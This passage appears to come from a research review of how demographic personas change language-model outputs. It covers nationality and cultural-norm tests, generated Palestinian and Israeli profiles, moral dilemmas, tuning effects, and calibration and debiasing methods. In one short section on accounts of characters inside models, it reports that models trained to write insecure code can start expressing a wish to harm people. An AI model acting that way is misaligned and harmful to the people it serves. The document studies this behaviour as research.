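A nationality persona can also change what a model says about other countries. Kamruzzaman and Kim gave GPT-4o and three smaller models personas from 193 countries and asked which nation came to mind for adjectives such as "peaceful" or "greedy and prodigal". With the control persona "a person", the 20 most frequent answers were all Western or Asian countries. With nationality personas, the models named countries from the persona's own region more often. Models with Eastern European personas named Eastern European countries about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent across all personas.

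Personas had more effect on which countries the models mentioned than on which ones they praised. Every model used mostly positive adjectives for Western European countries and others in their United Nations group, which includes the United States, while Eastern European countries received mostly negative ones. Some personas also reproduced political conflicts. The Russian persona was most negative about Ukraine, and the Indian persona about Pakistan.

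Kamruzzaman and Kim compared the models with real people by asking personas from ten countries whether they had a favorable view of the United States. In a 2023 Pew survey, the share of people with a favorable view ranged from 44 per cent in Hungary to 93 per cent in Poland. GPT-4o answered "favorable" 100 per cent of the time for nine personas and 99.67 per cent for the British one. Its rank correlation with the survey was −0.05, but that figure depends entirely on the British persona and does not measure how well the model can rank countries by how favorably their people view the United States.

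The American persona scored better when judging ten other countries, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.88, but a correlation can be high even when the answers lose most of the variation in opinion. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B rated six of the countries favorably every time and the other four never, and that split alone is enough to produce their correlation of 0.855. Their answers reflected which countries Americans tend to like, but not how many Americans like each one, such as the 59 per cent who viewed Mexico favorably and the 88 per cent who viewed Canada favorably.

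### Judging cultural norms

In *'A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?'*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested 36 personas on two collections of social norms. Whether a custom is acceptable in a country does not depend on who is answering, so questions about these norms resemble the accuracy tests described earlier. The personas varied in attributes such as gender, disability, education and appearance, but none stated a nationality.

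Personas lowered GPT-4o mini's average accuracy from 58.0 to 55.7 per cent on NormAd, a collection of stories set in 75 countries, and from 73.6 to 72.1 per cent on EtiCor, which covers five regions. Mistral 7B's accuracy on EtiCor rose from 12.5 to 35.6 per cent, but random answers to these yes-or-no questions would get half of them right. Most of Mistral's answers were probably unusable, so its improvement is weak evidence about cultural knowledge.

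The claim in the title is not well supported either. The woman persona did better than the man persona in five of eight comparisons, but in three of six when Mistral is excluded. Disability had a more consistent effect. In the three models other than Mistral, the physically disabled persona did worse than the able-bodied one on both collections. The largest gap was in GPT-4o mini on NormAd, where the disabled persona scored 50.7 per cent and the able-bodied one 56.3 per cent. The study again used the strict prompts from Gupta and colleagues, which may have widened these gaps.

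### Profiles of Palestinians and Israelis

In *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts*, Aizaz and Nguyen (2026) had models invent Palestinian and Israeli people rather than answer as them. The models did this while playing a journalist, a traveler, a UN peacekeeper, a local resident or a world leader. They filled in a template with attributes such as the person's job, social class and appearance. Only some prompts mentioned the war in Gaza. Each of five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, completed 640 prompts, for a total of 3,200 profiles.

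The models almost always described Israelis as middle class. They split Palestinians between the lower and middle classes, but when the prompt mentioned the war, most models described most of them as lower class. Llama 3.3 70B described every Palestinian child as lower class and every Israeli child as middle class. In Gemini's profiles, 42.5 per cent of Palestinian children worked as street vendors or water carriers, while the most common occupation for Israeli children across the models was student.

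Some of the poverty in these profiles reflects real conditions, since the war has destroyed livelihoods and schools in Gaza. Aizaz and Nguyen did not compare the profiles with population data, so their results show that the portrayal is unequal but not how far it departs from reality. The uniformity is easier to criticize, because no real population of children belongs entirely to one class.

An instruction to avoid harmful assumptions changed the profiles in unexpected ways. GPT-4.1 reduced its share of men from 76 to 45 per cent. Men were already a minority in the profiles from Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, yet both models replaced most of them with women and nonbinary people. More of the Palestinian profiles were students, but the class difference often remained. The models still used more words about fairness when asked to explain their choices, so these explanations are poor evidence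 that a profile has become more balanced.

### The Moral Machine experiment

Kim and colleagues tested whether personas change a model's moral choices the way group membership changes people's. They used 14 personas in seven opposed pairs and gave each the 10,000 self-driving car dilemmas described earlier. The models were GPT-4o from May 2024, GPT-3.5 from June 2023 and Llama 2 7B. The table shows each persona's distance from human preferences, where lower is better.

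| Personas | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 1.015 | 1.225 |
| Older / younger | 0.707 / 0.954 | 0.771 / 0.894 | 1.278 / 1.315 |
| Male / female | 0.736 / 0.878 | 0.860 / 0.915 | 1.278 / 1.177 |
| Eastern / Western | 0.717 / 0.837 | 0.694 / 0.783 | 1.180 / 1.095 |
| Less / more educated | 0.869 / 0.884 | 0.931 / 0.867 | 1.242 / 1.179 |
| Lower / higher income | 0.847 / 0.912 | 0.976 / 0.862 | 1.122 / 1.212 |
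| Not religious / very religious | 0.806 / 0.962 | 0.929 / 0.945 | 1.300 / 1.313 |
| Conservative / progressive | 0.901 / 1.160 | 1.077 / 0.994 | 1.174 / 1.259 |

Compared with using no persona, GPT-4o's distance was lower for six personas and higher for eight. Many of these changes are small. If the dilemmas were divided evenly among the nine features, each feature had about 1,100 dilemmas, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to about 0.04. The scores for education and income are therefore hard to distinguish from the score without a persona.

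The labels are also broad. "Older" personas were 32 to 75 years old and "younger" ones were 18 to 21. The Western personas included Brazilians and Russians, and the Eastern ones included Japanese, Indians and Saudis, so the difference between East and West is weak evidence about any one nationality.

### What the human comparison can show

These scores do not isolate the effect of a persona, because Kim and colleagues compare each persona with its own human group. They do not state which human group they compare with the model without a persona, but their charts show its answers alongside the average of all participants.

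If that average is the reference, the error from changing it cannot exceed the distance between it and the subgroup's preferences. Among people, preferences differed most by age and gender, so the error could be largest for the older, younger, male and female personas. Most participants were under 30 and men outnumbered women, so the average is probably closer to the preferences of men than of women, and of younger people than of older ones. This makes the improvement with the male persona more credible than the one with the older persona.

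This objection applies much less to the political result. Conservative and progressive participants made similar choices, so changing the human group used for comparison can explain little of the increase from 0.852 to 1.160 with the progressive persona. The two political personas also differed from each other by 0.48, GPT-4o's largest difference for any pair, and this measure doesn't use human answers.

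Social status accounted for much of the difference between the political personas. The conservative persona tended to save people of higher status, while the progressive persona tended to save people of lower status, reversing the model's usual preference. No human group in the study reversed its average preference on any of the nine features. GPT-4o seems to have applied a general association between conservatism and hierarchy to a situation where real conservatives and progressives mostly agree. The wording may have contributed, since "progressive" describes a person's values directly, while an age or income does not. Kim and colleagues used only one persona prompt, so they could not test how much the effect depends on the prompt.

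Refusals make the Llama 2 scores especially unreliable. The model gave a clear choice in 93 per cent of dilemmas without a persona, but in only 7 per cent with a conservative persona and 6 per cent with a very religious one. Its scores for those two personas therefore reflect only the few dilemmas it answered. GPT-4o gave a clear choice at least 90 per cent of the time with every persona.

All three models are old, and later studies only partly test whether the findings still hold. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same features and distance measure on newer models, including reasoning models, but compares them with the average of all participants. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) is a closer test because it uses the Moral Machine preferences of individual countries. It reports that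 a single persona moves a model's choices too far, which agrees with the political result in GPT-4o. It also cites an earlier test of 19 models in which most agreed only weakly with the preferences of each country.

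## Attributing a difference to training, prompt or evaluation

When a model answers differently when simulating a man than when simulating a woman, the cause may be its pretraining data, its instruction tuning, the wording of the prompt or the way the researcher scored the answers. The difference may also be accurate, because men and women sometimes give different answers. Changing one part of the experiment at a time helps tell these causes apart.

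| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model learned from | Give the personas to the base model | The difference is there before any tuning |
| Instruction tuning | Give the same prompts to the base and tuned versions of one model | The difference appears, grows or shrinks after tuning |
| Prompt wording | Reword the prompt and keep the personas | The difference depends on the wording |
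| Scoring method | Use a second score, or collect the answers in a second way | The difference depends on the score |
| Real difference between groups | Compare with answers from members of the groups | People differ in the same direction and by a similar amount |

Several causes can contribute to the same difference. In the offensiveness ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues collected, the instruction-tuned models' gap between the woman and man profiles was 0.046 too high. The base models already had 0.021 of this error, and the other 0.025 came with tuning. The split is approximate because the study had one more tuned model than base models.

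Computing a second score is the easiest check, so it makes sense to start there. Rewording the prompt takes more work but matters just as much, since Lutz and colleagues reduced stereotyping by using names or an interview format. Comparison with a base model is possible only if the developer has released one, and a difference in the base model is still only indirect evidence about the training text. Isolating the effect of that text would require training two otherwise identical models on different collections, which none of the studies below did.

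### How training changes the effect of an attribute

Zhou and colleagues studied seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each a base model and its tuned version. The pairs came from Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Tülu 3, which shares its base model with Llama 3.1. The 57 persona attributes ranged from age, gender and country to sleep quality, risk tolerance and media habits. The models chose between two answers to each of 226 questions about opinions, everyday decisions and other people's behavior. Four worked examples preceded each question so that the base models would also answer with A or B.

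For each question, the researchers changed one attribute and measured the change in the log odds of the answer, as in the speed-limit example. They then calculated a gain, the number by which one multiplies an attribute's effect in the base model to predict its effect in the tuned model. If x is the effect before training and y the effect after it, the gain that fits a set of questions best is:

g = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x²)

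The table shows a made-up example with one question and two attributes.

| Attribute | Effect in the base model | Effect in the tuned model | Own gain | Prediction with one shared gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Risk tolerance | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.72 |

The shared gain is (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 2.0) / (0.4² + 0.8²), or 2.15. Training reduced the effect of gender from 0.4 to 0.3, but applying the shared gain would more than double it. For a new question where gender has an effect of 0.2 in the base model, the predicted effect after training is 0.43 with the shared gain and 0.15 with gender's own gain.

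Adding more gains never worsens the fit to the questions used for fitting, so Zhou and colleagues fitted the gains on 181 questions and tested them on the other 45. Their score is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared effects. It is 100 per cent for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting no effect.

| Model | Score with one shared gain (%) | Change with separate gains (points) |
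|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 62.4 | +3.10 |
| Tülu 3 | 71.5 | +2.11 |
| Qwen2.5 | 77.0 | +1.28 |
| Qwen3.5 | 78.4 | +1.13 |
| Qwen3 | 72.8 | +0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.7 | +0.07 |
| OLMo 2 | 78.7 | −0.02 |

Using a separate gain for each attribute instead of a shared gain reduced error significantly only in OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5, after correction for the number of models. Even in OLMo 3, the typical error fell only from 1.054 to 1.010 log odds. Training changes some attributes more than others, but most of the error left by the shared gain varies from question to question rather than being stable for each attribute.

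### Supervised tuning and preference training

In OLMo 3, supervised tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type. But it weakened the effect of gender in all three question types. The study does not identify the reason. One guess is that the examples discouraged different answers for men and women. The weaker effect is not necessarily more accurate, because this part of the study has no human answers to compare it with. Tuning does not always weaken gender effects, as the offensiveness ratings above show.

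The next stage, preference training, teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. In OLMo 3 it changed persona effects by about as much as supervised tuning did, but the change was much closer to a uniform scaling. Multiplying every effect by the same number removed 73 per cent of the squared error that came from assuming no change, compared with only 3 per cent for supervised tuning. Preference training also had the higher figure in OLMo 2 (about 69 per cent, against 37 for supervised tuning) and Tülu 3 (about 78 per cent, against 36).

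Preference training is a plausible cause if a tuned model exaggerates all attributes by a similar factor, while supervised tuning is more likely if one attribute has changed relative to the others. Checking this requires copies of the model from each training stage. The pattern may not hold generally, since the evidence comes from only three series of small models.

### Patterns from other models and prompts

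Zhou and colleagues tested whether one model's gains could predict how training had changed another, in all 42 directions between the seven pairs. With one adjustment for overall strength, the transferred gains did worse than a single shared gain in 40 directions, significantly so in 29. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses, but the median improvement over a shared gain was only 0.03 points. In OLMo 3, transferred gains added 0.19 points on average with this adjustment, compared with 3.10 for the model's own gains.

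They also predicted one tuned model's effects directly from another's. The median score was 47 per cent, well below the 62 to 79 per cent for predictions from the model's own base version. The highest score, 70 per cent, came from using Tülu 3 to predict Llama 3.1. Developers tuned these two models separately from the same base model, so the result suggests that much of a persona effect comes from pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), although this is only one pair.

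The gains from training measured with the old and new prompt wordings had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 when the calculation included their shared average, and 0.15 to 0.63 when it did not. The high correlations mainly reflected that training had strengthened most effects. They were weak evidence that it had strengthened the same attributes most under both wordings.

An attribute's effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a psychological trait into a full profile, or replaced one of the values in it, the effect in the base models was only 2 to 10 per cent of its size in a short prompt. The profiles could run to thousands of words, so the trait may have lost influence because the text was long or because other details outweighed it. The edited lines did not include gender or race, but the result suggests that single-attribute tests may not predict what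 a detailed synthetic respondent will do.

The comparison with human surveys separates overconfidence from errors about which group is more likely to agree. In six of eight comparisons, the version that reacted more strongly to personas, always a tuned one, fitted the survey answers worse. Dividing its log odds by one constant, chosen using human answers, almost removed the disadvantage, so the disadvantage came mainly from overconfidence. The constant cannot change which of two groups a model rates as more likely to say yes, and the tuned models got this right only 57 to 70 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and two random halves of the human participants agreed 95 per cent of the time. Base models were right 54 to 70 per cent of the time, and training made a significant difference only in Llama 3.1, where it helped. In these models, tuning made the answers overconfident,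 but most of the errors about which group agreed more were already present in the base models.

### When a stated view conflicts with the group

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested stereotypes by giving each persona both a group and an opinion. Some personas held an opinion more common in their group than in the opposite one, such as a liberal who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. Others held an opinion less common in their group, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. In the study's Pew data, 44.5 per cent of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

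Seven models from 2023, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, wrote statements that the persona would agree with. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the stated opinion or its opposite, and its judgments closely matched human ones on a sample of 1,200. The table shows the average share of statements that supported the stated opinion.

| Topic | Opinion only, no group (%) | Opinion common in the group (%) | Opinion uncommon in the group (%) |
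|---|---|---|---|
| Politics (liberal or conservative) | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race (Black or White) | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender (man or woman) | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

The first column works as a control. Naming a group that usually holds the opinion made almost no difference, while naming one that usually doesn't lowered the share by 6 to 16 points. A real difference between the groups doesn't justify the error, because the prompt states what this person thinks. The group's typical view seems to have overridden the individual's.

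The source of the association is less clear because Liu and colleagues tested no base models. Versions of Llama 2 with only supervised tuning supported the stated opinion 81.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.8 per cent for versions that then had preference training. Models trained with another method based on human feedback reached 90.3 per cent, with the largest gains for opinions typical of liberals and women. These models had different training data, so the method may not be the only cause. The models that followed instructions better also tended to write less varied statements.

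The study also shows why a second measure matters. The researchers asked the models the original multiple-choice questions without a persona and noted which side they took. A model was easier to steer towards that side only 51.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The two tasks differ in their use of a persona as well as in their scoring, but a model's default survey answers evidently do little to predict which personas it can write for.

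### Alignment training and awareness of race

In *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), two scores lead to opposite conclusions about tuning. The paper compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B on stereotypes that link Black people with guilt, weapons and negative traits. Explicit prompts asked how strongly the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to match "black" and "white" with "wallet" and "revolver".

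| Version of Llama 3 70B | Explicit prompts, biased answers (%) | Implicit prompts, biased answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.6 | 64.1 |
| Instruction-tuned | 8.1 | 91.4 |

An unbiased model would score near 0 on the explicit prompts and near 50 on the implicit ones. Tuning therefore seems to have nearly eliminated the bias on one test and increased it on the other.

Sun and colleagues argue that the tuned model interprets "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts as colors, so its training against racial bias has no effect. To test this in the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the model's internal activations for these words into a new prompt about whether a hidden word referred to race or color. The copied activations favored color in the tuned model but slightly favored race in the base model. They then replaced the activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white". This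 reduced biased answers on the implicit prompts from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent, and it worked best in the early layers of the network.

The same evidence supports a less worrying interpretation: if the tuned model treats "black" as a color, matching it with "revolver" need not reflect an association with Black people. The 70B model gave almost the same result, 93.6 per cent, when the prompt stated that the words were colors. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the rate was 38.5 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The experiment is convincing evidence that tuning changed how the model interprets an ambiguous word, but weaker evidence that tuning increased bias against people.

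The prompt "You are a Black woman" is not ambiguous in this way, so the mechanism probably does not explain why a Black profile lowers agreement with Black raters. It could matter when a dataset or template gives race as a single word, such as "black" or "white".

### Accounts of characters inside the model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns in pre-training to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters, because predicting a text requires some representation of its author and the people in it. In this account, later training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give that answer. This would explain why models that learn to write insecure code can also start to express a wish to harm people.

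This account suggests that a demographic persona prompt calls up another character from the same repertoire. The prompt states a few facts, and the model fills in the rest from whatever went with them in its training text. A liberal persona would come with a full set of liberal opinions, which could explain why the models in the test by Liu and colleagues struggled with a liberal who favors military spending. The account would also explain why a base model's persona effects predict those of its tuned version fairly well.

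This application is conjecture. Marks and colleagues draw mainly on the Assistant's behavior and on internal features for traits such as sarcasm and secrecy, and they don't test gender, race or age. They are also unsure how completely their account explains the behavior of AI assistants. They warn that features kept from pre-training may be easier for researchers to find, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Because the account concerns how training shapes the Assistant, it doesn't predict that supervised tuning would weaken gender effects in OLMo 3 while strengthening most others.

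*The Assistant Axis* provides more direct measurements. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and teenager. They averaged the activations for each role and found the main directions in which the averages differed. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation. The direction that accounted for the most variation was very similar in all three models. It ran from roles like the Assistant (reviewer, consultant) to fantastical ones (bard, ghost).

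The directions in the base version of Gemma 2 were almost identical to those in the tuned version. Some of the similarity may come from the text, because the researchers gave the base model answers that the tuned version had written. A second test avoids this problem. When the researchers pushed the activations of two base models towards the Assistant, the models completed "My job is to" with more supportive and professional roles. Something like the Assistant therefore seems to exist before tuning.

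These measurements offer a possible reason why even a control persona changes a model's answers, since any role may move the model away from its default character. They are much less useful for explaining differences between groups, because most of the roles are occupations, personality types or imaginary beings. Teenager is one of the few roles with a clear age, and in Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 it lies at the same end of the second direction as amateur and procrastinator. This grouping looks like a stereotype but may mean little, because the direction as a whole seems to separate individuals from collective beings such as swarms and hives.

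A direct test would be to find the direction that separates "woman" from "man" in a base model's activations, then add it to the activations of the base and tuned versions with no persona in the prompt. If the answers then changed as they do with a persona prompt, this would be good evidence that the model learned the difference in pre-training and kept it through tuning.

### How much a faithful persona should change

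It helps to know how large a persona effect should be before looking for the cause of a small one. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) used regression to split the variation in people's ratings into a part that depends on the rater's characteristics, a part that depends on the text, and a remainder. The characteristics explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in nine of ten collections of ratings. The table shows five of these collections and, for comparison, how Americans voted for president in 2012.

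| Ratings or answers | Rater's characteristics (%) | Text (%) | Unexplained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4 | 44.0 | 54.6 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9 | 29.0 | 68.1 |
| Social bias in online posts | 3.1 | 72.7 | 24.2 |
| Irony in online posts | 9.1 | 19.8 | 71.1 |
| Toxicity of online posts | 10.6 | 24.3 | 65.1 |
| Presidential vote, 2012 | 71.9 | – | 28.1 |

The figures for toxicity and the vote include attitudes and behavior as well as demographics, so demographics alone would explain less. The email and Reddit collections match those Occhipinti and colleagues used, which helps in judging how large their results are.

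If characteristics explain a share R² of the variation, a group's average typically differs from the overall average by √R² standard deviations. For the Reddit comments, this is √0.029, or 0.17. If the ratings have a standard deviation of about one point on the five-point scale, a faithful persona would typically change the average rating by about 0.17 points. The woman profile in the report's first example changed the model's average rating by 2.3 points. A shift that large might be right for an unusual comment, but it can't be typical of a faithful persona.

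The possible gain in accuracy from using the rater's characteristics is also small. If a model already predicted exactly how people in general rate each Reddit comment, the remaining variation would be 71.0 per cent of the total without those characteristics and 68.1 per cent with them. Perfect use of the characteristics would reduce the typical error by about 2 per cent, since √(68.1/71.0) ≈ 0.98.

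Demographics may explain more of the variation in ratings than the regression estimates, because the regression includes only simple, additive effects. It would miss a group that is more sensitive to one kind of insult but not to others. A small group can also differ greatly from other raters without explaining much of the variation. If a group makes up a share p of the raters and its average is d standard deviations away from everyone else's, it explains p(1 − p)d² of the variation. A group with 5 per cent of the raters and a difference of one standard deviation therefore explains less than 5 per cent, so the overall figure does not justify ignoring such a group.

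### Gains that cannot come from demographics

Hu and Collier also gave the raters' profiles to GPT-4 and several other models from 2023. Personas improved some results, but usually not by much. The largest gain was in Llama 2 70B on one collection of toxicity ratings, where the share of variation its predictions explained rose from 17 to 40 per cent. The raters' characteristics explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in those ratings, so information about the raters can hardly account for the 23-point gain. The longer prompt may simply have helped this base model use the rating scale. A control persona of the same length could have been used to test this.

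Personas helped more on survey questions where the personal details predicted people's answers well. Hu and Collier used 21 questions from the 2012 American National Election Studies, each with two sets of personal details. When the details were strong predictors, the best large models came fairly close to a regression trained on people's answers. One version of Tulu 2 70B captured about 81 per cent of the variation that the regression explained. When the details explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in people's answers, the models often captured none of it.

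*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) used judgments by people from 45 countries on whether English and Spanish tweets were sexist. Six people judged each tweet. The researchers reduced these people's characteristics to 56 combinations of gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. Gender and age had no significant effect on the judgments once the analysis allowed for differences between tweets and between individuals.

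The study's summary attributes 8 per cent of the variation to demographics, but the analysis does not support this figure. It reports variances of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual raters and 0.30 for language. A logistic regression also has a fixed residual variance of π²/3, or 3.29. The three reported variances make up 92.3 per cent of the total, which is the share the study attributes to differences between tweets. The other 8 per cent is the residual, which does not include demographics. Tweets alone account for about 79 per cent and individual raters for 13 per cent.

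Some attributes did matter, but in combination. Other things being equal, Black raters had 5.5 times the odds of White raters of calling a tweet sexist, and raters in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of raters in Europe. In the statistical model, these ratios multiply to about 0.3 for a Black rater in Africa, who would therefore be less likely than a White rater in Europe to call the tweet sexist. A persona that states only "Black" could thus move a language model's answer in the wrong direction for some of the raters it is meant to represent.

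Mohammadi and colleagues then gave the 56 profiles to four models. The table shows the accuracy of their judgments.

| Model | English, no persona | English, persona | Spanish, no persona | Spanish, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

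Most of the changes are within the sampling error for 326 English and 366 Spanish tweets. The score also counts the majority's judgment as correct, so a persona that accurately reproduced a dissenting group's judgments would lose points. These results show that personas did not help the models predict the majority's judgment, but they don't measure how well each persona matched its own group.

If a persona does not change a model's answers, the real groups may not differ on those questions, or the model may have ignored the persona. To tell the two apart, a researcher can add a few questions on which the groups are known to differ, such as how they voted. If the persona changes only the answers to the added questions, and in the right direction, the lack of change on the original questions is probably correct.

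## Reducing unwanted differences and representation gaps

Some remedies aim to keep an irrelevant attribute from affecting the output, and others aim to make a simulated group resemble the real one. A remedy for one problem can worsen the other. In the offensiveness ratings from Occhipinti and colleagues, for example, instruction-tuned models overstated the difference between Black and White raters by 0.036, but removing the difference entirely would raise the error to 0.070. Removing the models' gender gap would help, because women and men gave almost the same ratings.

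### Leaving the attribute out

The simplest remedy is to delete the attribute from the prompt. This suits tasks with a correct answer, if the model cannot infer the attribute from other information. An application can stop inserting a user's gender into the system prompt, but the user's name, dialect and earlier messages may still affect the answer.

Leaving out the attribute could make survey simulations less accurate. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, predict how American demographic groups had answered questions from five survey datasets. Each prompt either described nobody, named the country ("You are from USA"), or stated the group's attribute ("You are Male"). The table shows the average total variation distance from the real answers, where lower is better. The last two columns show results for longer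 personas, which the model either invented for each group or derived from real people's shopping histories.

| Survey data | Nobody | Country | Attribute | Invented persona | Shopping persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.160 | 0.163 |
| Pew, wave 26 | 0.189 | 0.173 | 0.178 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| Pew, wave 29 | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.130 | 0.157 | 0.160 |
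| SocSci210, subset MP3DR | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.323 | 0.330 | 0.309 |
| SocSci210, subset NJ5DX | 0.241 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.191 | 0.208 |

Naming the country reduced the distance by 0.018 on average, and naming the attribute instead reduced it by only 0.001 more. These figures come from single runs, so differences of 0.01 or so may be noise. The table also averages over all groups, so naming the country may work less well than naming the attribute for a group whose views are far from the national average.

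### Instructions and kinder personas

Telling a model not to stereotype takes one sentence, but the evidence that this works is poor. The instructions that Gupta and colleagues tried in 2023 had little effect on accuracy, and a similar instruction in the study of Palestinian and Israeli profiles often failed to remove the class difference. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (Feng, Fang and Evans, 2026) cites two further studies from 2025. Sivakumar and colleagues found that no prompting method consistently stopped a model's biases from carrying over into its answers, and Yang and colleagues attributed some apparent successes to flawed measures.

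Feng and colleagues tested whether a kinder personality makes a model fairer, since earlier research had found that agreeable and honest personas can reduce measured bias. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 adopt personas that were high or low in one of six personality traits. These personas had no demographic attributes, so the experiment tests a possible remedy rather than the effect of group identity.

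In one test, the models continued sentences about different demographic groups, and a program scored the sentiment of each text from −1 to 1. If μ_i is the average score for group i, the two measures are:

between-group gap = average of |μ_i − μ_j| over all pairs of groups

amplification gap = between-group gap with the persona − between-group gap without it

Suppose three groups have averages of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The differences between them are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.2, so the between-group gap is 0.2. If a cheerful persona raises all three averages by 0.3, the texts sound kinder on average, but the between-group gap is still 0.2 and the amplification gap is 0.

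The personas changed the overall tone a good deal, but the gap between groups changed significantly in only a small minority of 144 comparisons. In GPT-4o mini, high agreeableness narrowed the gap between racial groups by 0.11, while high openness widened the gap between religious groups by 0.09. In Llama 3.1 8B, low agreeableness widened the gender gap by 0.28. Feng and colleagues conclude that personas redistribute bias instead of reducing it. This conclusion fits GPT-4o mini better than the other two models, where the gap usually showed no reliable change.

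They also used questions that give too little information to answer, such as which of two people committed some act, so the correct answer is always "unknown". The bias score is the number of stereotyped errors minus the number of other errors, as a percentage of all questions. Without a persona, GPT-4o mini scored 0 on gender and race but 70 on physical appearance, and no persona systematically lowered the models' scores. The category scores in the paper's text are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per category, so a change of a few points could easily be noise. But the average of 54.5 across categories for Llama 3.1 8B with a low-honesty persona is unlikely to be noise.

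Short descriptions of a trait are a small intervention, and longer personas might have a larger effect. For now, developers who try this remedy should measure the gap between groups, because measuring only tone would lead them to mistake politeness for fairness.

### Calibrating overconfident answers

Temperature calibration corrects the overconfidence of instruction-tuned models without retraining them. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

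p'_k = p_k^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + … + p_K^(1/T))

A T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly. The temperature setting for written answers works the same way, but here the researcher chooses the T that best fits a sample of human answers. With two options, the formula divides the log odds by T. The table shows a made-up example with T = 6.

| Share answering "yes" | People | Model | Model after calibration |
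|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Men | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

Calibration reduces the error from 30 points to 3 for women and from 44 to 13 for men. But the model still predicts more support among men, and no positive T can reverse that order. Calibration also can't move a prediction across 50 per cent, so it can't correct a prediction that most of a group accepts an answer when most of them reject it. It never changes which option is most likely, so it doesn't help when a persona causes errors in mathematics.

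Zhou and colleagues fitted one T per model by minimizing the cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the human shares:

loss = −(q_1 ln p_1 + … + q_K ln p_K)

The method needs little data. Group percentages for 32 questions worked almost as well as percentages for 84, and a T fitted on some waves of a survey also worked for another wave. But a T fitted on the base model did not work for the tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, so T needs to be fitted again for each new version.

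After calibration, seven tuned models had losses between 0.661 and 0.680. Always predicting an even split would give a loss of 0.693, and perfect predictions would give 0.582, so the models achieved only 12 to 29 per cent of the possible improvement over an even split. Stating the group's attribute lowered the loss by only 0.006 to 0.015 in the four models for which Zhou and colleagues report this comparison.

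### Backstories and behavioral records

A richer persona gives the model more context than a list of attributes. Moon and colleagues (2024) used backstories, which are life stories generated by a language model. Zhou and colleagues cite this work as evidence that backstories can improve the match with human answer distributions. But an invented story contains no new information about real people, so it can only draw out what the model has already learned, including stereotypes.

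In a related test, shown in the table above, Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented a varied set of personas for each group, and these did worse than a single attribute on four of the five surveys. This shows that added detail can make a simulation worse, but it does not refute Moon and colleagues, because the invented personas were not full life stories.

Lee and colleagues also derived personas from people's film reviews, purchases or survey answers. The model used each person's records to generate a description and infer the person's demographics. For each group, the researchers chose the 30 matching personas with the most confident inferences, had the model predict a distribution for each, and averaged the results.

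Personas from shopping histories did worse than a single attribute on four surveys, and those from film reviews did worse on three, partly because wrong guesses about demographics put people in the wrong groups. Using survey participants' recorded demographics to assign the personas improved the predictions in every test. For example, the distance on the General Social Survey for personas from one Pew survey fell from 0.184 with guessed demographics to 0.159 with recorded ones, which was still worse than the 0.151 for a single attribute.

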